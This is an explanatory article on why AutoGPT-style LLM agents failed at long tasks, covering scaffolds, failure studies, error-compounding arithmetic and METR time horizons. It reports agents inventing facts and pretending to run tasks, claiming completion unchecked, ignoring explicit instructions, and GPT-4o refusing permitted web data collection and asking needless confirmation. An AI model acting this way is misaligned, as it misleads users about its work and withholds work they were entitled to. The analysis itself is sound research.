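# Reliability of Autonomous LLM Agents: Why AutoGPT-Style Systems Struggled and What Error Correction Requires

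## How AutoGPT turned a language model into an agent

An autonomous LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can plan, use software tools and act on the results with little human help. A person supplies a goal, such as researching a market or repairing some code, and the program keeps prompting the model for its next action until the model outputs a signal that it has finished or someone stops the program. The idea became widely known in the spring of 2023 through two free programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI. Both could produce a plausible plan for almost any goal but seldom finished a long task. People have since disagreed about whether making such agents reliable requires better software around the model, better models, or a theory that nobody has developed yet.

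### The parts of an agent

A language model continues the text it is given. It processes text as tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones, and it gets most of its abilities from learning to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents. OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the announcement of the model behind the first popular agents, also describes a later stage of reinforcement learning, or training on rewards. The model produces outputs, a scoring method grades them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. For GPT-4, the grades came from human feedback and were used to bring the answers closer to what users wanted.

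The text given to the model is called the prompt. The prompt and reply together must fit into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the prompt must repeat any earlier information it needs. Using GPT-4 did not permanently change the model either. According to OpenAI, it "does not learn from its experience".

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold (also called a wrapper or harness), an ordinary program that runs the loop, supplies the tools and determines what the model sees. The model makes a tool call by writing the name of a tool and its inputs. The scaffold carries out the call and puts the result into the next prompt. A step is one turn of this loop, in which the model reads its context, picks an action and receives a result. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from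 receiving the goal to stopping.

In the spring of 2023, GPT-4's standard context window was 8,192 tokens. OpenAI also offered limited access to a 32,768-token version, which it equated with about 50 pages, so the standard window held 12 or 13. (The 128,000-token window that some later accounts give for GPT-4 arrived only in November 2023, with its successor, GPT-4 Turbo.) The goal, the list of tools, the history of the run and the next reply all had to fit in the standard window. At three cents per thousand prompt tokens and six per thousand reply tokens, a step that filled it cost roughly 25 cents, and the user paid for the same history again at the next step.

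### The forerunner

The loop is older than AutoGPT. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a language model both reason in writing and choose actions, which researchers had mostly studied separately. In the paper's notation, the agent at step $t$ has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, made up of the observations and actions so far, and picks its next action $a_t$ from a set $A$ according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. ReAct enlarges the set to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. An action $\hat{a}_t$ from $L$, called a "thought", changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation. It is only added to the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, where it influences what the model writes next.

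For question answering, $A$ held three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase in it, and finish with an answer. The model, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, learned the format from a few worked examples in the prompt. The gains on these tasks were modest. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct got 27.4% exactly right, against 25.7% for acting without thoughts and 29.4% for reasoning without Wikipedia. On FEVER, a test of checking claims, the figures were 60.9%, 58.9% and 56.3%, in the same order. ReAct did far better in a text game and a simulated web shop, where it beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 and 10 percentage points. But the model sometimes repeated the same thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop.

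Why ReAct worked is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its success in the text game to worked examples that closely resembled the task, and finds that changes as small as swapping in synonyms in those examples could undermine it. If that is right, AutoGPT may have copied the form of ReAct without what made it work, since its prompt contained no worked examples. The pattern has lasted even so, and *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) still presents thought, action and observation as a general paradigm.

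### Spring 2023

Toran Bruce Richards, the Edinburgh-based founder of a small company called Significant Gravitas, wrote AutoGPT in March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, dates the upload to 30 March, but Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the repository as created on 16 March. The later date is most likely that of the public launch, because Soter quotes a post from that day in which Significant Gravitas showed a demo and invited people to try the code.

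Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the venture capital firm Untapped Capital in Seattle, built BabyAGI after noticing people using ChatGPT as a co-founder and carrying out whatever business steps it proposed. He recalled on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public* that he asked himself, "Could you just remove the person from that equation?" He set out to prototype an autonomous startup founder in a weekend. BabyAGI's loop copied his own working day. He told Fast Company Middle East that he starts with the first item on his list, adds tasks as the day goes on, and reorders them at night. A friend supplied the name. According to noze's *BabyAGI*, the published code dates from 3 April and is about 100 lines long.

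AutoGPT became one of the fastest-growing projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Within weeks it had more stars (users' bookmarks) than the programming language Python, according to Chen's *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, a technical essay for the investment firm Sequoia. AutoGPT had 166,200 stars by September 2024, and Ecosyste.ms later counted 178,271. SourcePulse's *babyagi by yoheinakajima* lists 22,148 for BabyAGI. Stars reflect people's curiosity about a project, not how much they use it. Nakajima moved the original BabyAGI into an archive in 2024.

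### One turn of AutoGPT's loop

The clearest account of a turn comes from a developer who spent a night doing the scaffold's work by hand, feeding AutoGPT's prompts to GPT-4, and described it on OpenAI's forum in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*. The goal was "write a short story about flowers". (Users were often more ambitious. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023), a copy from that April, has "Increase net worth" as its first goal.)

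The prompt opened with a role and an instruction to make every decision without asking the user for help. It then listed the goals and a few constraints, including a warning that short-term memory held about 4,000 words, so the model should immediately save important information to files. A numbered list gave 20 commands, including searching Google, browsing a site, reading and writing files, running Python code, starting a helper agent on the cheaper GPT-3.5, sending a tweet, doing nothing, and declaring the task complete. A section on performance called for constant self-criticism and as few steps as possible. The last part specified the format of the reply.

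That format was JSON, a notation with labelled fields that a program can read. Under "thoughts" the model had to fill in a thought, its reasoning, a plan, a criticism and a summary to speak to the user. Under "command" it had to name exactly one command with its inputs. For the flower story, GPT-4's first plan was to research the meanings of flowers, draft and edit the story, make a cover image and tweet the result. The criticism was a reminder to avoid plagiarism and clichés, and the command was a Google search for types of flowers and their meanings. Because a model writes from beginning to end, the criticism could affect the command that came after it but could not change the plan already written. Chen also describes a separate call in which the model reviewed the proposed action.

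Next, the scaffold extracted the command from the model's reply and, by default, paused for the user's approval. A printout from Jina AI, a software company, shows that the user could authorize that command, authorize the next several, quit, or type in feedback. After approval, the scaffold ran the command and saved the result and the model's whole reply to an external memory.

This memory was typically a vector database, which stores each text with an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the texts whose embeddings are closest to that of a query. According to Chen, a plain file worked just as well. To build the next prompt, the scaffold repeated the fixed instructions, then added the texts retrieved from memory, as much recent history as the window allowed, and a final request to determine the next command. On the first turn there was nothing to retrieve,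 so the scaffold used the placeholder "I was created", as *Decoding Auto-GPT* shows.

The forum developer found what looked like a bug at this point. Each reply entered the next prompt twice, once from memory and once from the history, which wasted space in a context window of a dozen pages.

### BabyAGI's three prompts

BabyAGI had no menu of commands. It kept a to-do list and called the same model with three different prompts. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, from the makers of a popular library for chaining model calls, reprints the prompts and the loop:

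1. The scaffold takes the first task off the list.
2. It searches a vector database for up to five related earlier tasks and sends the model the execution prompt, which holds the objective, those earlier tasks and the current one.
3. It stores the model's reply as the result.
4. It sends the task-creation prompt, with the latest result and the tasks still open, and adds whatever new tasks come back.
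5. It sends the prioritization prompt, which asks for the list in a better order and forbids removing anything.

Then it starts again. Nothing in this version ends the loop except an optional cap on the number of turns.

The guide's sample objective is a weather report for San Francisco, starting from the single task "Make a todo list". The list held five tasks after one turn and nine after two. The second turn produced a forecast of 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and the third a range of 60 to 70. The model had no access to weather data, so it made both up (the guide says BabyAGI can "pretend to execute tasks"). The ranges differ because the search in the second item of the list above returns the names of earlier tasks, not their results, so the model didn't have the earlier range when it wrote the new one.

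Nakajima's original did not act on its answers either, as Kahn reports, but other developers soon built versions that did. LangChain's companion guide, *BabyAGI*, replaces the execution prompt with a small ReAct agent that can search the web. Later explainers sometimes confuse the designs of AutoGPT and BabyAGI. For example, Belcic's *What is AutoGPT?* credits AutoGPT with the agents for creating and prioritizing tasks that distinguish BabyAGI.

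### Three possible answers

Both programs rely on GPT-4 for almost all their competence and add only a few hundred words of instructions and some bookkeeping. So when they failed, it was not obvious what to fix. After an afternoon with the code, Chen asked for a better web browser, a smaller set of actions and better error handling, but added that truly working agents would also have to wait for better models.

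One possible answer is the software around the model. On this view, the model is good enough, or nearly so, but a crude scaffold hinders it by filling the context window with duplicates, returning confusing error messages and offering unnecessary commands. The test is to change only the scaffold and count how many long tasks the agent finishes. The best evidence would be a 2023 model that did well in a modern scaffold. The forum developer's repairs are a small, informal case. Removing the helper agents roughly halved the number of model calls, and the developer thought the new version was far better, but didn't measure how often either version succeeded.

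Another answer is training, defined broadly to include every method people already knew: larger models, reinforcement learning on whole tasks, longer context windows, and learning on the job. The way to test this answer is to keep a plain scaffold fixed and change the model. The ReAct experiments provide an early hint. With two smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods. After further training on 3,000 successful runs, it was the best of the four, even though the loop had not changed. The questions rarely took as many as seven steps, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that take hundreds. The other ingredients need their own tests, such as giving one model a larger window, or checking whether an agent does its fiftieth task of a kind better than its first.

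Without the words "already knew" in that definition, every later advance could count as part of the training answer. Reinforcement learning for agents qualifies because Yao and colleagues named it as a promising next step in 2022, before AutoGPT existed.

The remaining answer is new theory, meaning a result or method that does not yet exist, such as a general way for an agent to detect and undo its own mistakes without an outside check. This answer would gain support if agents stopped getting better at long tasks and kept failing in the same ways, even as scaffolds, models, context windows and practice all kept growing. It is harder to establish than the other two, because a plateau might only mean that nobody had trained agents on the right tasks. Steady improvement by known methods would count against it, but a new idea might still be needed to get agents from usually right to almost never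 wrong.

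## Where the early agents broke down

Better software, better training and new theory would each fix different faults, so the dispute depends partly on what went wrong. The evidence from the spring of 2023 is mostly anecdotal. Users posted descriptions of failed runs, and a Tom's Hardware reviewer who tried AutoGPT and BabyAGI for a couple of weeks found no practical use that either handled well. Two research groups later counted failures systematically in newer programs with newer models, and found many of the faults AutoGPT's users had complained about.

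### Eight ways for a run to fail

The best-known fault was looping, in which an agent kept trying something that had already failed. Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, mentions tweets about agents that were still stuck after a whole night. Forgetting may be part of the explanation. The documentation of AgentGPT, a similar program that ran in a web browser, warned that agents tend to forget their earlier actions after a few turns, and an agent with no record of a failure may repeat it. But the ReAct agents of 2022 also repeated themselves in runs short enough for the full history to stay in the prompt, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. A failed action often adds little more than an error message to the prompt, so the same action may again be the most likely continuation. Xiao instead blamed the small number of commands and GPT-4's limited ability to break a problem down into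 them.

Other agents planned without getting much done. Chen compared them to entry-level consultants, who are very good at describing plausible solutions and very bad at executing them. AutoGPT's format encouraged this by requiring a plan in every reply, even when the agent didn't need a new one. In *AutoGPT stuck in brainstorming*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes asking GPT-3.5 to advertise a nonprofit. The agent listed sensible steps, from researching similar organizations to choosing media channels, and then did "Researching" or "Brainstorming for Key ideas" more than 20 times in a row. An agent can always do more research, and it gets no error message when it should move on. BabyAGI's original version was an extreme case because it could only write text.

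Drifting from the goal is harder to explain, because AutoGPT's scaffold repeated the user's goals in every prompt. But the prompt also contained pages of search results and the model's own earlier thoughts, which could distract it from those goals. One user asked AutoGPT for a dinner menu of three appetizers, two main courses and two desserts, plus a grocery list. The agent found an article with recipes, then tried to work out which appetizers were easy and could be made in advance, which the user hadn't asked. The article didn't include that information, so the agent got no further, even though it seemed to have already found suitable recipes.

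Agents also acted on invented facts. Chen asked one to plan a birthday party for a daughter who likes unicorns. To find any earlier notes about her interests, it issued a command to read a file named "daughter_preferences.txt", which did not exist. The prompt specified which commands the model could use but left it to fill in the inputs, and a model trained to continue text will supply a plausible file name. This did little harm because a missing file produces an error, but BabyAGI's made-up weather forecast for San Francisco produced no error. Later models also invented details. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), an analysis of 900 runs, describes models guessing how a database was organized when they could have looked, and replacing missing items with plausible alternatives.

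AutoGPT's external memory could retrieve unhelpful texts because it selected them by their similarity to the current situation. An agent that had just failed to open a website, for example, might retrieve records of its earlier failures to open websites. In April 2023, retrieved texts could take up 2,500 tokens, nearly a third of GPT-4's standard context window, so a poor selection left less room for the history the model needed. BabyAGI's inconsistent forecasts are a documented case of bad retrieval. According to AutoGPT's documentation, its developers later removed support for four vector databases because changes to the memory system had made them incompatible. The databases were evidently not essential, though their removal doesn't prove that retrieval did more harm than good.

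Even when a tool reported a problem, the model could misread the report. In Chen's example, an agent tries to fetch a tweet and gets the reply "403: Unauthorized". A person would suspect that they needed to log in. The agent couldn't work out what to do next, which Chen attributes to it not recognizing that Twitter might respond differently to a logged-in user. (The message is also confusing, because the standard web code for "unauthorized" is 401, while 403 means "forbidden".) A correct reading might not have been enough, because AutoGPT had no command for logging in and its prompt included an instruction not to ask the user for help.

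*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) describes a clearer case of misreading. A supervising agent told a second agent to log in to a phone app with an email address and a password. The second agent had just displayed the app's instructions, which specified the account's phone number as the username. But it entered the email address, got the reply "Invalid credentials", and asked the supervisor for the correct username and password. The supervisor never learned about the phone number, and the logins kept failing.

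Some agents declared success too early. An AutoGPT run could end when the model issued the task-complete command, without the scaffold checking the result. Adding a reviewer did not necessarily help. Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program written by ChatDev, a system in which several agents play the roles in a software company. The program accepted illegal moves but passed every round of review because the reviewing agent checked things like whether the code compiled, not whether the program followed the rules of chess.

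Every step cost money, whether or not the agent made progress. Xiao estimated that a small task, such as finding a Christmas recipe, took 50 steps and would cost $14.40 if every step filled GPT-4's context window. A Thanksgiving recipe would cost another $14.40, because AutoGPT couldn't save a successful sequence of actions for reuse. The estimate is probably high, since the first steps of a run don't fill the window, and Xiao gives no data to support the figure of 50 steps. Even in a successful run that Cemri and colleagues examined, two agents took ten rounds of conversation to fetch ten songs from a playlist, although a single request could have returned them all. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) still lists endless or idle running among the ways agents fail.

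### How one early mistake can spoil a run

The following invented trace shows how these faults combine. A user asks an agent to find out how many people visited the Milford town museum last year and to write a grant application using that figure.

1. The agent searches the web for the museum's visitor numbers. The top result is about a museum in a different Milford, and the agent takes its figure, 48,000.
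2. Following the instruction to save important information, it writes "Milford museum: 48,000 visitors last year" to a file. The note leaves out the web address.
3. It opens the right museum's website to learn about the building and finds a mention of "our 6,000 yearly visitors". It decides that this must be an old figure.
4. It divides 48,000 by 300 opening days, gets 160 visitors a day, and concludes that the museum's two rooms are badly overcrowded.
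5. It drafts an application for money to build an extension.
6. It checks the draft by searching its memory for the visitor figure. The closest match is the note from step 2, which agrees with the draft.
7. It declares the task complete.

Every command worked, and the arithmetic is right. The mistake came in step 1, and most of the later steps were reasonable for a museum with 48,000 visitors. Step 3 was the best chance to recover, but the agent already had a figure in its notes, and a weak reason was enough for it to keep that figure. The check in step 6 could not have caught the error because the agent compared its answer with a copy of that answer.

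### Two studies that counted failures

*Exploring Autonomous Agents* (Lu, Li and Huo, 2025), which shares its main title with Chen's essay, tested three free frameworks: TaskWeaver, MetaGPT and AutoGen. All three divide the work among cooperating agents, typically one that plans, one that writes code and one that runs it. The 34 tasks involved collecting information from web pages, analyzing data and handling files. Each framework tried each task once with OpenAI's GPT-4o and once with the smaller GPT-4o mini, for a total of 204 runs. An answer counted only if it exactly matched the correct one.

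Of the 204 runs, 100 succeeded and 104 failed. The success rate ranged from 38% for AutoGen with GPT-4o to 59% for TaskWeaver with GPT-4o mini. The researchers left out tasks that seemed completely unsolvable, so these rates don't measure what such agents could do in general.

The smaller model did better in all three frameworks. Most of its advantage came from the web tasks, where it succeeded in 14 of 36 runs and GPT-4o in 8. In the logs, GPT-4o often wrote a valid plan and then stopped to ask for needless confirmation or refused to collect data from websites. The researchers call this overthinking, but some of it looks more like a side effect of safety training. Each combination was run only once, so chance may also explain part of the gap.

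Three of the researchers then read the logs of the failed runs and sorted the causes by phase:

- In planning, the agent divided the task badly, planned steps that the other agents couldn't carry out, or repeated a subtask that had already failed.
- In execution, it ignored useful tools, wrote faulty code, or lacked a file or software package that it needed.
- In producing the response, it lost part of the conversation, used the wrong format, or ran out of turns.

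The full scheme uses finer subdivisions and has 19 causes. One agent failed to find a column in a table because the column's name contained an extra space. It tried to fetch the whole row, got an empty result, and kept failing until it reached the turn limit. TaskWeaver's success rate rose quickly between the third and tenth turns, but allowing more turns after that added very little.

Cemri and colleagues studied seven multi-agent systems, including MetaGPT and AG2, a descendant of AutoGen, so the two studies overlap. They report benchmark results for six of the systems. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, but the tasks differed too much to compare the systems fairly. Six experts helped label the transcripts, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each.

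To test whether people could apply the labels consistently, three annotators independently labeled the same five runs. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The first attempt scored 0.24, which is very weak. After they rewrote the definitions, two new batches of five runs scored 0.92 and 0.84. The average of 0.88 is strong agreement, but it covers few runs. OpenAI's o1 model reached a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels, and it then labeled the runs that people had not.

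The scheme has 14 kinds of failure in three categories. In the version of April 2025, which covers just over 200 runs, they were distributed as follows:

| Category | Share of all failures | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.8% | Repeating steps (17.1%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (14.0%) |
| Task verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early (7.8%) |

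The last row understates how often checking failed, because when a reviewer missed an agent's mistake, the researchers attributed the failure to the original mistake. Cemri and colleagues later expanded the collection to more than 1,600 runs.

Both studies used models that are now old. Lu, Li and Huo used versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from the summer of 2024. Cemri and colleagues began with GPT-4o and Claude 3 and later added others, including Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. The kinds of failure have lasted longer. In December 2025, Cemri and colleagues worked with researchers at IBM to apply their scheme to newer models, and mistaken verification was still nearly universal.

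The studies disagree about why agents get stuck in loops. Lu, Li and Huo list loops under planning and attribute them to a model that cannot learn from its errors, while Cemri and colleagues list them under specification and attribute them to rigid turn-taking rules. The transcripts are not enough to settle this, because either cause could produce the same repeated step.

### Bad plumbing, weak models and silent errors

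Ordinary code could have prevented some of the early failures, whatever the model. The scaffold could have shown the model which files existed, retrieved results along with task names, provided a way to log in, and stopped a run that had spent too much. It could also have caught exact repetition, which Chen thought software could easily detect. Much of AutoGPT's bad reputation probably came from faults like these.

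In other cases the model had what it needed and used it badly. The phone app's instructions were on display, and the recipes for the dinner menu seem to have been too. When Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a version of the word game Wordle that picks a new word every day, it used a short fixed list of words, and did so again after they explicitly ruled that out. They blame the design of the system rather than the model, noting that clearer roles for the agents raised ChatDev's success rate by 9.4 percentage points with the same model. That is good evidence that design matters, but it doesn't show that a stronger model would have failed in the old design. Ignoring an explicit instruction also looks at least partly like a weakness of the model.

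The remaining failures gave the agent no sign that anything was wrong. BabyAGI's invented forecast looked like any other forecast, and ChatDev's chess program compiled. Loops leave a visible trail of errors or repeated steps that a program or a better model could detect. To catch these other failures, somebody has to decide in advance what to check and what to check it against, which isn't always possible. A chess program can be tested against the published rules, but a party plan is harder to check because only the family knows what the daughter wants besides unicorns. A stronger model helps only if it checks for errors when nothing seems wrong, and even recent ones often don't. The coding agents in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) typically stopped once the tests passed, and when they had misread the assignment, their own tests contained the same misreading.

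## How small errors add up over a long task

The Milford museum run failed because of one early mistake. Even an agent that rarely makes such mistakes can be unreliable at long tasks, because they give it many chances to make one. Simple arithmetic shows how large this effect could be. The main disagreement is about whether the arithmetic describes real agents.

### A chain with no repairs

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$. Suppose also that $p$ stays the same throughout the run, that the steps are independent (a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely), and that any wrong step ruins the task. Two steps both go right with probability $p \times p$, and $n$ steps all go right with probability $p^n$. To find the number of steps that the agent can complete with some chosen probability $s$, set $p^n = s$ and take logarithms of both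 sides. This gives $n \ln p = \ln s$, so the length is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

The table gives this length for four levels of step accuracy, to the nearest step.

| Steps the agent gets right | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | Length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

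Xiao estimated that AutoGPT needed 50 steps to find a Christmas recipe. An agent that got 99% of its steps right would complete 50 steps without a mistake about 60% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 8%.

The same formula shows that halving a small error rate per step roughly doubles the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, because that length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% adds only half a percentage point on a test of single steps, but it extends that length from about 69 steps to 138.

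*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. For the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time to rise from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, step accuracy has to rise from 50% to about 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. A graph of accuracy would seem to level off while the length kept doubling. The paper adopts the no-repair assumptions only for this illustration, but its experiments, which the next section covers, found that accuracy doesn't stay constant during a run.

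Tasks have to be much shorter if an agent must complete them almost every time. An agent with a 99.9% chance of getting each step right can do 693 steps if it needs to succeed half the time, but only 10 if it needs to succeed 99% of the time. The first length is about 69 times the second for any per-step success rate $p$.

### LeCun's argument that language models are doomed

Yann LeCun, then at Meta, argued in *Objective-Driven AI*, a 2023 lecture at MIT, that errors compound in the same way from token to token. LLMs are autoregressive, so they generate one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. LeCun let $e$ be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which is $p^n$ with $p = 1-e$. He concluded that autoregressive LLMs are "doomed" and that the problem is "not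 fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still making the argument at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land.

LeCun's proposed redesign would plan by searching through sequences of actions. Its central part is a world model, which predicts the state each sequence would lead to. Other modules give each predicted state a penalty based on how far it is from the goal and whether it breaks any safety rules. The system looks for the sequence with the lowest total penalty, carries out the first action or two, and plans again. For the world model, he favored a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract representation of what comes next and ignores unpredictable details. In a conversation, the system would first plan a representation of the whole answer, and then a language model would turn it into words.

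Planning with a world model may not prevent errors from adding up. If the model is slightly wrong about each step, its predictions will also drift away from reality over a long plan, and LeCun's slides list planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve. Observing the real world again after each action gives the planner some protection, but an LLM agent also makes a new observation whenever it receives the result of a tool call.

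Few critics dispute the algebra. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts it but questions whether errors in real systems are constant, independent and impossible to undo.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. When they cluster in a few runs instead, more runs finish without a mistake. If an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong overall but makes all its mistakes in a tenth of its runs, perhaps because it misread the task, it gets 10% of the steps wrong in those runs and none in the others. It would complete 69 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, instead of the 50% that the formula gives for the same average accuracy.

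Many errors also do no harm. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide tokens into a few key ones, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and a majority that grammar and the surrounding text make easy to predict. With $k$ key tokens among $n$, their formula is

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the error rates for the two groups. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended heavily on distant context. If each of 1,000 tokens had a 1% chance of being fatally wrong, the whole text would almost never be right. If only 90 of them could be fatal, it would be right about 40% of the time.

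This weakens LeCun's argument less than Arbuzov and colleagues suggest. If key tokens are always 9% of the total, success still falls exponentially, only about eleven times more slowly, and a text of 10,000 tokens would again almost never be right. To avoid exponential decline, they have to assume that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing. They present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities together on one benchmark. The assumption may be plausible for a long essay on one subject, but it seems less plausible for an agent, because a ten-hour programming job probably contains more decisions that matter than a one-hour job.

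The objection about repair came up in April 2023, three months before the MIT lecture, in response to earlier slides and a tweet in which LeCun had made the same argument. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* (the writer Gwern, according to Arbuzov and colleagues) replied that "inner monologue works". When a model reasons in writing, it can write a wrong answer, detect the mistake and correct it, so the chance of ending up wrong can fall as the text gets longer. This refutes the claim that errors can only accumulate, but it doesn't show how often models detect their mistakes, which a later section covers.

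A commenter in the same discussion gives what is probably the best defense of LeCun. A model trained to imitate human text learns to continue what people wrote, but when it generates text, it has to continue its own output, which differs slightly from anything in its training data. Each odd token makes the next prediction a little less reliable. In the commenter's example, a model analyzing a chess game writes that the queen has been captured when it hasn't. Chess books don't contain that mistake, so the model has few examples of how to recover and continues as if the queen were gone. A participant who tried this with GPT-4 got decent, legal moves until about 30 moves into the game, when the model suggested three illegal ones.

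If this account is right, the main fault lies in learning by pure imitation, not in generating one token at a time. The defender of LeCun agreed, saying that a model would stay coherent if it had seen enough of its own mistakes followed by corrections, but doubted that anyone could ever collect such a dataset. Reinforcement learning produces something like it automatically, because the model practices on its own runs, mistakes included, and training rewards the runs that recover. So the most convincing version of LeCun's argument supports better training at least as much as it supports new theory. The argument also leaves out part of the problem. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that snowballing errors explain only how a model might fail to carry out a plan, and a model might also be bad at planning in the first place.

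Miranda suggests settling the matter by measuring how often a system succeeds at different task lengths, then checking whether $(1-e)^n$ fits the results better or worse than a model in which the system can return from a wrong track to a right one with some probability at each step. Miranda also expects the important contrast to be between models with and without a verifier, meaning anything that judges whether an output is right.

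The strict version of the argument is hard to believe for agents. Under LeCun's assumptions, an agent that generates 100,000 tokens in a run and succeeds half the time can make a fatal error on only about seven tokens in a million. It seems more likely that most of the errors models make are harmless or get corrected than that models have become that accurate.

### Measuring a task by how long it takes a person

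The formula depends on the number of steps in a task, which is hard to say for real tasks. One agent may write a program in a single step where another takes twenty. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem by measuring task length in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

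Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia took a minute, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation took nine, and writing a script to convert data between formats took 56. The longest took eight hours or more, such as making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

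To find these times, METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and collected more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, which limits the influence of very slow attempts. Only about half the human attempts succeeded on tasks that took a minute or more.

AI agents then attempted the same tasks, and an automatic scorer marked each run as a pass or a failure. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts its success rate from the length of the task. A later analysis by METR (2026) writes it in a form equivalent to

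$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the fraction is one half. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any other success rate $p$:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, the 50% horizon was about an hour and the 80% horizon about 15 minutes, which implies a $\beta$ close to 1. Across models, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. Both had doubled about every seven months since 2019. (Horizons have since grown to many hours, and a later section gives the recent figures.)

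A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The long tasks are supposed to be hard to divide among people, such as debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes another fault. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 one-hour math problems counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could share the work.

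### Ord's half-life

Kwa and colleagues chose their curve because it fits well, and similar curves are common in the analysis of exams. It doesn't explain why success falls with length. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the reason might be as simple as radioactive decay. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, borrowed the idea of a hazard rate from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given that nothing has failed so far. If it is constant, the chance of success halves with every additional stretch of a fixed length, and this length is the 50% horizon:

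$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

This is $p^n$ again, with $n$ counting minutes of human work instead of steps, so nobody needs to decide where one step ends and the next begins. The predicted success rate for an hour-long task is the same whether we treat it as one piece, six ten-minute pieces, or pieces of different sizes.

In Ord's model, an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work by carrying on, because doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a one-day horizon has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

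Under this model, the horizon at success rate $p$ is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, $\ln p / \ln 0.5$. This is about 1/3 for 80% success, 1/7 for 90% and 1/70 for 99%. METR reported a fraction of 1/4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 80%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement, but comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon (METR, 2026). If an agent improved only on the hardest tasks, its 80% horizon could even fall.

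Ord found that the half-life curve fitted METR's data about as well as the original curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from their mistakes. He called the evidence suggestive and said that other sets of tasks might behave differently.

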